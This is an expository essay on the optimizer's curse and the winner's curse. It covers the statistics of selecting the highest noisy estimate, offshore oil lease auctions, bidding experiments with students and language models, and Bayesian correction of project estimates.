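# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse: why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

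## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The optimizer's curse occurs when someone estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate, taken alone, is right on average. At auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate the worth of one object, the most optimistic bidder tends to win, and the winner tends to pay too much. Statisticians use "winner's curse" more loosely, for any estimate singled out because it was high. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the usual term is maximization bias, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a synonym of "optimizer's curse". Strictly, maximization bias and the optimizer's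 curse are different quantities, and the difference matters in practice.

A plant breeder who wants to know which of ten wheat varieties yields most might grow each on one small plot. Each variety has a true value μ, the average yield it would give over an endless series of such plots. The yield from the one plot is an estimate V, which differs from μ by some error because some plots have better soil or more birds than others. The expectation of a random quantity, written E[ ], is its average over endless repetition. An estimate is unbiased if its expectation equals the true value, E[V] = μ. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong, because its errors average to zero only over many repetitions. The standard deviation σ, the square root of the average squared error, measures the typical size of these errors. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of them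 lie within one σ of zero and about 95 percent within two.

### The proof

Let b be the option that is truly best, and c the option the breeder chooses because its estimate is the highest. Two lines are enough:

V(c) ≥ V(b), since c has the highest estimate of all, b's included.

E[V(c)] ≥ E[V(b)] = μ(b), since the estimate of b is unbiased.

So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best true value, μ(b). No option is worth more than μ(b), so the highest estimate is also, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option the breeder picked. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives much the same argument. The argument requires b to stay the same from one repetition to the next, but it doesn't require a normal distribution, independent errors or a common σ. Unbiasedness holds for each option by itself but does not carry over to c, the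 option with the highest estimate, because the identity of c changes with the noise.

The inequality is almost always strict. Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the excess over μ(b) is zero only if every truly best option is certain to have the top estimate. A large enough lead can guarantee this when errors are bounded. As de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) point out in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, noise can never change the winner if no error can exceed 1 in either direction and the best variety is more than 2 ahead of the next. Normal errors have no upper limit, so the excess can become tiny but never reaches zero.

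The same result follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function, meaning that its value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. Suppose two estimates come out as (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Each estimate averages ½, so the maximum of the averages is ½, but the maximum of every pair is 1. Taking the maximum of each pair keeps the high errors and discards the low ones that would have cancelled them in an average. In symbols, E[max V] ≥ max E[V] = max μ.

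### Bias, disappointment and regret

Three different quantities measure how far a choice by highest estimate goes wrong:

- *Maximization bias* is E[max V] − max μ, the expected highest estimate minus the highest true value.
- *Disappointment* is E[V(c)] − E[μ(c)], the expected estimate of the chosen option minus the expected true value of that same option.
- *Regret* is max μ − E[μ(c)], the value lost because the choice sometimes falls on the wrong option.

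Since V(c) is the highest estimate, adding the first and the third gives the second:

disappointment = maximization bias + regret.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive this identity for experiments that compare treatments. They call the disappointment the "selective" winner's curse and the bias the "global" winner's curse. The identity holds in each draw as well as on average. Suppose two varieties have true yields of 10 and 9, and the plots give estimates of 9.5 and 10.5. The breeder picks the second variety, whose estimate is 0.5 above the best true yield and 1.5 above its own true yield. The difference of 1 is the yield the breeder loses by not planting the first.

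Berman and colleagues conclude from this that regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimated value. A breeder who subtracts the same amount from all ten estimates will be less disappointed but will still plant the same wheat. To reduce regret, a correction has to change the ranking at least some of the time.

### Two options with normal errors

The case of two options can be solved exactly. Suppose the better option's true value is higher by d, and both estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The choice depends only on D, the better option's estimate minus the other's. D is normal with mean d and standard deviation τ = σ√2, because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add. Below, φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x.

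We choose the worse option when D falls below zero, which has probability Φ(−d/τ). Each such mistake loses d in value, so the expected regret is dΦ(−d/τ).

The error in D is the better option's error minus the worse one's. Because the two are equally noisy, the better option's error is on average half of D's error, and the worse option's is on average minus half of it. The better option wins when D is positive, and the worse one wins when D is negative. The average of D's error is τφ(d/τ) if cases where D is negative count as zero, and −τφ(d/τ) if cases where D is positive count as zero. Disappointment is the winner's average error, which is half the first average minus half the second, or τφ(d/τ). The maximization bias is therefore τφ(d/τ) − dΦ(−d/τ).

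For σ = 1 the formulas give these values:

| Gap d | Chance of wrong choice | Disappointment | Regret | Maximization bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Regret is zero when the options are equal, because no choice is wrong. It peaks at about 0.24 when the gap is close to one standard deviation, then fades once mistakes become rare. The bias drops quickly as the gap widens, but disappointment hardly changes at first. At a gap of one standard deviation, disappointment is more than twice the bias, so someone who measures only how far the top estimate exceeds the best true value will greatly underestimate how far the chosen option falls short of its own estimate.

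More data helps by reducing σ, the standard deviation of each variety's average. Quadrupling the number of plots per variety halves σ. When the true gap between the two varieties is 1, this cuts disappointment from 0.44 to 0.10, regret from 0.24 to 0.08 and bias from 0.20 to 0.03. If the two varieties were equally good, disappointment and bias would only halve.

### More options, and other kinds of error

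Among n equally good options whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the winner is the option with the largest error, and the expected overestimate is σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum has no simple general formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares methods of computing it, lists 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Each added option raises the maximum by less than the one before, and it is 2.51 for a hundred options and only about 6.45 for ten billion.

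A standard bound explains the slow growth. For any positive number s, Jensen's inequality puts exp(s·E[max error]) at or below the expectation of exp(s·max error). That is in turn no more than the sum of the n separate expectations, which for normal errors comes to n·exp(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s leaves

E[max error] ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2,

and the best choice of s makes the right-hand side σ√(2 ln n). As the textbook treatment in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes, the errors need not be independent. The options need not be equally good either: *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) states the bound as the highest true value plus σ√(2 ln n). For small n it is a poor estimate of the actual size (2.15 against a true 1.54 for ten options), but the rate is right. For independent normal errors the expected maximum is also at least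 about 0.68σ√(ln n), a lower bound due to Kamath that *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) quotes.

The shape of the errors matters more as n grows. If each error is uniform, equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, the winner's error cannot exceed ε however many options there are. Ben-Haim's notes state that n independent estimates all lie below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate does. For uniform errors, it follows that the largest of n errors is on average n/(n+1) of the way from −ε to ε, so the expected overestimate is ε(n−1)/(n+1). That is ε/3 for two options, ε/2 for three and 9ε/11 for ten.

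What if nothing is known about the errors except their standard deviations? Aven (1985), in *Upper (lower) bounds on the mean of the maximum (minimum)*, gave a bound for this case. Aven's applications were network flows and the completion times of projects, where the maximum arises because a project ends only when its slowest chain of tasks does. The bound on the maximization bias is

√( ((n−1)/n) · (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ),

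or σ√(n−1) when all the standard deviations are equal. Van Hasselt describes it as tight for independent, identically distributed estimates. That is a slip. Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, show what it takes to reach σ√(n−1): a kind of lottery in which one option, picked at random, gets an error of +σ√(n−1) and every other option gets −σ/√(n−1). Such errors are anything but independent. For independent errors with a common distribution the ceiling is σ(n−1)/√(2n−1), a result that Bertsimas and colleagues trace to Gumbel and to Hartley and David. The next table sets these side by side for equally good options, in units of σ.

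| Options n | Uniform errors | Normal errors | √(2 ln n) | Ceiling, independent errors | Aven's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 7.02 | 9.95 |

For a given σ, the overestimate with two to four options is almost the same whether the errors are uniform or normal. With a hundred options, you can say very little about its size from σ alone, because it depends mainly on how often errors of several standard deviations occur.

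### Why equal options are the worst case

All the figures in that table assume that the options are equally good, and gaps between them can only lower the bias. De la Pena and colleagues give a short proof. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, and each true value is at most μ(b), so the highest estimate is never more than μ(b) plus the largest error. The bias is therefore never more than the expected largest error, which is exactly the bias when the options are equally good. Disappointment has the same upper limit, since the error of the chosen option cannot exceed the largest error. The estimate is thus most misleading when the options are equally good, and in that case nothing is lost by choosing one over another.

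Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the disappointment for three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ and whose estimates have normal errors with σ = 1. It is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1, 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. The original paper gave 0.22 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2, and Ben-Haim's notes still reprint those figures. Smith and Winkler attribute the discrepancy to an error in their simulation model. The original figures look very much like the maximization bias without the regret. At Δ = 2, the chance of a wrong choice is 0.08 and a wrong choice nearly always gives up 2 in true value, so the regret is 0.16. Adding this to the original 0.05 gives the corrected 0.21.

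With many options, a list of gaps becomes unwieldy, and it is easier to treat the true values as normally distributed. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a model of how errors pass through hiring panels, auctions and leaderboards, uses λ for the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The average overestimate is then its value for equally good options multiplied by √(1−λ). If λ = 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten options is overestimated by 1.09σ on average, instead of 1.54σ. Even at λ = 0.9, which most people would call a good test, the average overestimate is about 0.49σ.

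### Shared errors and unequal noise

An error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one has the highest estimate. For example, if a wet summer raises the yields of all ten varieties by the same amount, their order stays the same. Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by one unit with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher one is too high by half a unit on average. The average overestimate is zero if the two errors are always in the same direction, and a full unit if they are always in opposite directions, because one estimate is then always too high.

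When errors are normal and every pair has the same non-negative correlation ρ (zero for unrelated errors, one for identical ones), each error can be split into a part common to all options and a part of its own. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this decomposition to bound the maximum. The common part shifts every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which option wins, and it averages to zero. The expected overestimate among equally good options is therefore multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. In the two-option formulas, τ is replaced by σ√(2(1−ρ)), which reduces disappointment, regret and bias. This is a good reason to test all candidates on the same plots or the same questions. The winning estimate can still be inaccurate in any single season, because it contains the common error.

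Unequal noise has the opposite effect, by favouring the options the chooser knows least about. In an extreme case given by Arbuzov, ten bidders value an object that is worth the same to all of them, and one of them has a perfect estimate. That bidder has the highest estimate only when the other nine all underestimate the object's value, which happens about once in five hundred auctions.

None of these formulas can be used directly to correct the overestimate, because it depends on the true gaps between the options, which the chooser does not know. Using the gaps between the estimates instead works poorly. When two options are equal, their estimates still differ, so a formula that uses the observed difference subtracts too little, and this is the case where the overestimate is largest. For two normal populations, no estimator of the larger true value is unbiased at every gap.

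## Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico and the winner's curse in auctions

In an auction for an oil lease, all the companies are estimating the worth of the same tract of seabed, so the true values behind their estimates are known to be equal. A bidder can therefore calculate how much to subtract from the highest estimate. But no company sees its rivals' estimates before it bids, so each has to correct its own estimate for a selection that takes place later, when the government opens the sealed bids.

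### How Atlantic Refining learned to bid less

The US government began auctioning leases on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS), the federal seabed, in 1954. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) describes the rules. A tract typically covers 5,000 or 5,760 acres. Before a sale, companies may make seismic surveys, which use echoes to map the rock, but they may not drill on the tract. Each company then submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder pays what it bid whether or not it finds oil. In the early decades the government also took a sixth of any later revenue.

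In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company won nearly every tract it bid on at one Gulf sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in its research department, later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that everyone in the company knew the bids had to come down. The geologists lowered their estimated chances of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and a researcher named Bill Campbell took off about another 30 percent. None of them knew the others were also making cuts, and Atlantic bought nothing. Campbell and Bob Clapp then simulated the bidding in 20,000 random trials, and from 1967 the company based its offshore bids on their model. It typically bid about 30 percent of what it thought a tract was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

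Capen, Clapp and Campbell named the winner's curse in their 1971 paper, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. They wrote that, apart from cheap land bought before 1950, the oil industry had earned a lower return in the Gulf than the local credit union would have paid. They argued that this happened because a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are right on average for all the tracts it bids on, they can still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, found that the claim holds much more generally.

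The effect could be large because the companies disagreed so much. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, repeats the engineers' figures. The highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent.

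### One value, many estimates

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and that value can differ from bidder to bidder. Most real auctions mix the two. Kagel points out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2003) that someone may buy a painting partly to enjoy it and partly to resell it. An oil lease is close to pure common value, since any company would get much the same price for the oil.

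Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the severe version, the winner pays more than the object is worth and loses money. In the mild version, the object is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner makes less than expected but may still profit. A company that values a tract at $50 million, gets it for $30 million and finds it to be worth $40 million suffers only the mild version, which is disappointment in the sense defined earlier. Kagel warns that many theorists also apply the name to the gap between a naive estimate and a correct one, even when every bidder allows for the gap and none suffers from the curse.

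### How much to subtract for winning

Suppose that each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the tract's true value V, and that the company knows nothing else about V. If its estimate is x, then V is equally likely to lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, so x is a fair guess at V.

Now suppose that the company has three rivals and that x is the highest of the four estimates. If V were x − ε, then x would be as high as an estimate can be, and all three rivals would certainly be lower. If V were equal to x, each rival would have an even chance of being lower, and all three would be lower one time in eight. If V were x + ε, no rival could be lower. So low values of V are now much more likely than high ones. With n bidders, we weight each possible V by the chance that all n − 1 rivals fall below x, and the weighted average is

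E[V | x is the highest] = x − ε(n−1)/(n+1).

For uniform errors, the discount is the average overestimate, which is 0.6ε with four bidders and 0.75ε with seven. If ε is $10 million, a company with an estimate of $50 million should expect the tract to be worth $44 million if it wins against three rivals and $42.5 million if it wins against six. Capen and colleagues asked how a bidder should feel about having beaten 50 others. In that case the discount would be 0.96ε.

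A losing bid costs the company nothing, so its bid matters only if it wins. The company should therefore value the tract as it would if it already knew it had won. Economists call this conditioning on winning.

A company that bids the full $44 million only breaks even on average, so it has to bid less to make a profit. Having more rivals affects its bid in two opposite ways. It increases the discount for winning, which is a reason to bid lower, but it also brings the next-highest bid closer, which leaves less room for profit and is a reason to bid higher. In this example the two effects cancel. If every company bids ε less than its estimate, none can gain by bidding differently, so these bids are a Nash equilibrium. With four bidders, 0.6ε of the reduction corrects the overestimate and 0.4ε is profit, while with seven the split is 0.75ε and 0.25ε. The company with the $50 million estimate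 bids $40 million in both cases. Near the lower end of the range of possible values, the equilibrium bid even falls slightly with more rivals. A bidder who considers the competition but forgets the discount will raise the bid instead.

### Jars of coins and a company for sale

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first controlled test of the winner's curse. They auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to 419 MBA students at Boston University, who bid in groups of 4 to 26. Each jar was worth $8.00, which the students didn't know. Their average guess was $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. Students bid more when their estimates were higher but did not bid less when they had more rivals. Kagel criticizes the experiment because a few grossly inflated bids strongly affected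 the average, and because the students got no results until the end and so could not learn.

People make the same mistake when they have no rivals. Samuelson and Bazerman showed this in 1985 with a problem that Thaler reprints. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and it is worth 50% more to you. The owners know its value to them and will accept any offer at or above it. What should you offer?

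The owners accept an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. It is then worth $30 on average to them and $45 to you, so you lose $15 on average. You lose an average of a quarter of any positive offer the owners accept, so the best offer is nothing. Most people instead offer between $50 and $75, reasoning that the company is worth $50 on average to the owners and $75 to the buyer. More than 90 percent of the subjects made a positive offer, with or without real money at stake. In a later study, 69 students played the game 20 times and saw the result after each round. Five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and their offers drifted up towards the end.

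Holt and Sherman (1994) changed the range of values to test whether buyers offer too much simply because they enjoy winning. If the company is worth between $50 and $100 to its owners, the best offer is $100, which they always accept. A buyer who overlooks that a higher offer also brings in better companies calculates a best offer of about $81. In such versions the mistake leads to offers that are too low, which love of winning cannot explain. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, report that Holt and Sherman could move offers in either direction.

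### Kagel and Levin's auctions

Kagel, Levin and their colleagues turned the uniform example into an experiment. A computer drew the value, each subject received an estimate within ε of it, and the highest bidder won and paid their bid. Subjects started with some cash, saw all the bids and the true value after each auction, and dropped out if they went bankrupt. The table shows the average profit per auction from Kagel's survey and the profit the winner would have earned in equilibrium.

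| Subjects | Bidders per auction | Actual profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, first nine auctions | mixed | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience | 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience | 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, ε = $18 | 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, ε = $18 | 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Among the beginners, 82 percent of winning bids exceeded the expected value given the highest estimate, and about 40 percent of the subjects went bankrupt. Subjects with some experience did reasonably well in small groups, but many of them lost money in large groups because they bid more when they faced more rivals, while the equilibrium bid stayed the same or fell. Thaler's column gives slightly different figures for this experiment, with a loss of $0.88 in the large groups.

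Kagel and Levin also announced the lowest estimate before some of the auctions. In equilibrium this should raise the price, because everyone except the holder of the highest estimate takes it as good news. In the large groups it should have raised the seller's revenue by $1.78 per auction, but revenue fell by $1.79. The most optimistic bidders had overestimated the value, and the announcement led them to bid less. An open auction with a rising price also partly corrects such overestimates, since bidders can see when others drop out. With seven inexperienced bidders and ε at $12, the winner's average loss was $3.75 with sealed bids and $1.80 with a rising price.

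Hansen and Lott (1991) objected that overbidding may have been rational, because a subject with $5 left can lose only $5, however bad the purchase. But a reckless bid is most profitable against few rivals, and the subjects overbid most against many. Kagel and Levin also calculated that $4.50 in cash was enough to make the gamble unprofitable even with ε at $30, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. Lind and Plott (1991) nearly eliminated bankruptcies by giving subjects a second, safe source of income, and still found the curse. I think these results answer the objection, but the very experienced subjects in the table are a better reason for caution. They no longer lose money, so the severe version of the curse can wear off with practice, although they still give up half of the available profit with four bidders and four fifths of it with seven.

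Practice at bidding in one setting doesn't seem to carry over to another. Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran a similar experiment with managers of construction firms, who bid on contracts for a living, and the managers did no better than students. The researchers suggested that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade but not the reasoning behind them.

Economists still disagree on how to model the mistake. In the standard model, cursed equilibrium, bidders know how often their rivals bid high or low but treat those bids as unrelated to the value of the object. Cohen and Li find this odd, since bidders with enough experience to predict their rivals' bids accurately should also have noticed their own losses. In their alternative, bidders still ignore the link between bids and value, but they need not predict their rivals' bids correctly, which suits a tract that is auctioned only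 once. Cohen and Li also cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, in which people bid against computers that copied the bidders' own past behaviour. The results count against the idea that bidders hold false beliefs about their rivals. Bidders seem instead to have trouble reasoning about winning before it has happened.

Language models make the mistake too. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had copies of GPT-4o bid against each other for an object of common value. The average winner lost 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, and no winner in the groups of seven made a profit. When the winner paid only the second-highest bid, the average winner gained 1.30 with four bidders and lost 2.83 with seven. GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, deviated from the theoretical benchmark by less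 than 1.4 percent in sealed-bid auctions with private values, but by 30 percent when the value was common and the winner paid the full bid. Skill at calculating a bid is evidently not enough to avoid the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues compare GPT-4o's results with human losses of $1.68 and $3.68, but those figures come from a different experiment by Kagel and Levin, in which one bidder knew the exact value. The comparable human results are the $4.32 profit and $0.54 loss in the table.

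A model can bid high for reasons other than the winner's curse. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave six small reasoning models a menu of bids and the estimates they needed to pick the best one. Their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu, even though the task had no common value to misjudge.

### Do oil companies overpay?

Oil companies have far more at stake than students, and they employ specialists. Cox and Isaac argued in 1984 that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because every bid already contains the discount and the winner earns on average what it expected. Kagel mentions that oil companies might complain of a curse to persuade rivals to bid less. Capen's account lends this some support. The head of research at Atlantic saw the plan to publish the bidding method as "legalized collusion", since the whole industry would gain if everybody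 bid lower.

The lease records do not settle whether winning bidders suffered the winner's curse, because their calculated profits depend on the accounting. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983), whose results Thaler reports, followed 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Of these, 62 percent were dry and another 16 percent produced but still lost money. The average lease lost $192,128 in present value at a discount rate of 12.5 percent, even though oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel in the years after the sales. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied nearly the same leases using a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation. They found that the companies made a profit, even with oil held at its price on the day of the sale. A dollar received ten years after the sale is worth 31 cents at 12.5 percent and 61 cents at 5 percent, although the two rates are not strictly comparable because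 Mead and colleagues did not remove inflation from their prices. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also left out the cost of exploration before the sale, which overstates the profits.

Even proof that the companies lost money would not show that the winner's curse was the cause. Mead and colleagues blamed the poor returns of the first five sales on excessive enthusiasm about how much oil there was. If all the companies shared that enthusiasm, their estimates were too high on average even before the auction, and adjusting for the fact that the winner tends to have the highest estimate would not have corrected that bias.

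A better test is whether each firm would have earned more by scaling its bids up or down. For 18 firms and consortia, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau multiplied all of a firm's bids by the same factor, left its rivals' bids unchanged and looked for the factor that would have earned the firm the most. For 12 of the 18, the best factor was below one, meaning they had bid too much. The median was 0.68, and Texaco's best factor was 0.15. Thaler takes this as support for the curse, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation uses hindsight and includes luck. If each firm's best factor were equally likely to be above or below one, 12 or more of the 18 would fall below one about one time in eight. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau conclude that most firms seemed to know that their estimates for the tracts they won were too high, and that some may have underestimated by how much.

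They also found that companies lost money on tracts with seven or more bidders, consistent with the winner's curse. But the average unexplored tract attracted only three or four bids, and no company knew in advance how many there would be. A company that correctly allows for three rivals will overpay when eight bid, and will make up for it on tracts where it has only one.

In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) dealt with this by counting potential bidders, the companies that had shown an interest in the area, and comparing bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. On tracts with more than six potential bidders, the bids were consistent with equilibrium. On tracts with six or fewer, companies overbid because they overestimated the tracts' value. If they had neglected the curse, they would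 have overbid more on tracts with more rivals, because the discount needed to correct for it grows with the number of rivals. A model in which companies ignore what winning implies did not fit the data. I think this is the strongest evidence on the early leases, and it supports the view that the industry as a whole understood the problem, whether or not Texaco did.

### Later leases

*Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* (Haile, Hendricks and Porter, 2010) covers the record up to 2006. In 1982 dollars, companies made an average profit of $1.60 million per tract on leases sold from 1954 to 1972, while the government collected $13.35 million per tract. On leases sold from 1980 to 1982, companies lost $12.32 million per tract. They had probably expected oil prices to keep rising, which was again an error they all shared. From 1983 the government offered far more tracts at once, bids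 per tract fell by more than half, and companies made $6.25 million per tract over the next five years. However, fewer bids do not always mean less of a curse. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter note that a company that wins unopposed may have to conclude that its rivals looked at the same tract and didn't want it.

Bidders disagreed about as much after three-dimensional seismic surveys became standard as they had before. On tracts with at least two bids, the gap between the top two bids was 44 percent of the winning bid before 1980 and 48 percent from 1998 to 2002. Walls calls this gap the "overbid" in *Winner's curse* and finds that in deep water since 2010 the winning bid has averaged more than double the next one. In 2012 Statoil bid $126 million more than it needed to for a single block.

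Such gaps, including the one between $900 million and $370 million in Alaska, measure how much winners could have saved if they had known the other bids, but they do not show that the winners paid more than the blocks were worth. In the uniform example, every company shades its bid by exactly the right amount, and the top two bids still differ by 2ε/(n+1) on average, which is also the winner's average profit.

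A company that shades its bids also wins fewer leases. Capen said that many managers disliked his method for this reason and would rather buy leases than maximize profit. The results of a sale often took five to ten years to come in, and by then the people responsible had been promoted or transferred. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when its bidding department began to cut bids so far that the company won very few auctions, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill.

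## Three projects in a decision analysis: the optimizer's curse and its Bayesian correction

A company choosing among its own projects has no rivals to outbid, but it still tends to fund the ones it has overvalued. Unlike bidders for an oil tract, who are all estimating the same value, the company is estimating several values that may differ. To decide how far to mark down the most promising project, it needs some idea of how much the true values vary. The standard correction represents this with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has estimated them.

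### From capital budgeting to a named curse

Keith Brown raised the problem in a two-page note in the Journal of Finance, *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (1974). Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992) summarizes the argument that because firms turn down projects with low estimates, the estimates for the projects they adopt look too optimistic afterwards. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a choice delivers and what the chooser expected from it.

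Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, in a paper for decision analysts, who estimate the expected value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They define the true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. A $50,000 study only approximates it, and a full calculation might cost millions. The true value is an average over good and bad luck, so one bad outcome is little evidence about the estimate, and the curse becomes visible only across many decisions.

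In a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman, which Rasmusen cites, 80 percent of financial officers at large American firms thought that revenue forecasts for new projects were too high. Of these officers, 37 percent blamed deliberate exaggeration and 36 percent inexperience, but selection would produce overestimates without either. Records of actual results are less clear. The World Bank's forecast returns on its projects rose from 17 percent in 1968 to 29 percent in 1980, while later estimates of the real returns averaged 16 percent. Pressure to lend more may explain the rise. In Beardsley and Mansfield's 1978 study of one large company, 26 forecasts for new products and processes were too optimistic and 25 too pessimistic.

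### What the withdrawn figures measured

In February 2007, Smith and Winkler withdrew the disappointments they had reported for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. Tim Nieman, of Geomatrix Consultants, had alerted them to an error in the simulation that produced the figures. The withdrawn figures looked like maximization bias, and exact calculation, with σ = 1 as before, confirms the resemblance.

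At Δ = 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, the middle one 22 percent and the worst one 5 percent. The expected true value of the chosen option is therefore 0.73 × 1 + 0.22 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.68. The highest estimate averages 1.22. Subtracting the best true value, 1, gives the maximization bias, 0.22, which is the withdrawn figure. Subtracting 0.68 instead gives the disappointment, 0.54, which is the corrected figure. The difference between the two, 0.32, is the regret.

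The same comparison works at other values of Δ, because this example has an exact solution:

disappointment = √2·φ(Δ/√2) + φ(√2·Δ)/√2

regret = Δ·[Φ(−Δ/√2) + Φ(−√2·Δ)]

The two terms in the square brackets are the chances that the middle option and the worst option get a higher estimate than the best one. Maximization bias is the first line minus the second.

| Δ | Expected highest estimate | Expected true value of choice | Maximization bias | Printed in 2006 | Disappointment | Printed in 2007 |
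|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2.2 | 2.24 | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

After rounding, the formulas match both columns of Smith and Winkler's table to within 0.01 in all sixteen rows. The simulation almost certainly compared the highest estimate with the wrong true value. At Δ = 1.6, an analyst picks the best option 87 percent of the time but should still expect a disappointment three times as large as the 2006 paper reported.

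### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Suppose that the true values of a company's projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that an estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value μ after seeing V is proportional to the prior probability of μ times the probability of getting V if μ is true:

exp(−(μ − m)²/2s²) · exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

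The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives (m − μ)/s² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0, and solving for μ gives

posterior mean = (1 − λ)m + λV, where λ = s²/(s² + σ²).

The posterior mean is the expected true value once V is known. It is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, and the estimate's weight, λ, is again the share of the variance in estimates that comes from real differences between options. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the real differences, the estimate moves halfway towards the prior mean. If their standard deviation is twice as large, it moves four fifths of the way.

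### Why the posterior mean does not disappoint

Let M(i) be the posterior mean of option i given all the estimates, and let k be the option for which it is highest. Once the estimates are in, k is settled and M(k) is a fixed number. The expected true value of k, given those estimates, is M(k) by definition:

E[μ(k) | V] = M(k).

This holds for every set of estimates, and therefore on average over all of them, so E[μ(k)] = E[M(k)] and the expected disappointment is zero. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors. It also holds for any rule for choosing k from the estimates, not just choosing the highest posterior mean.

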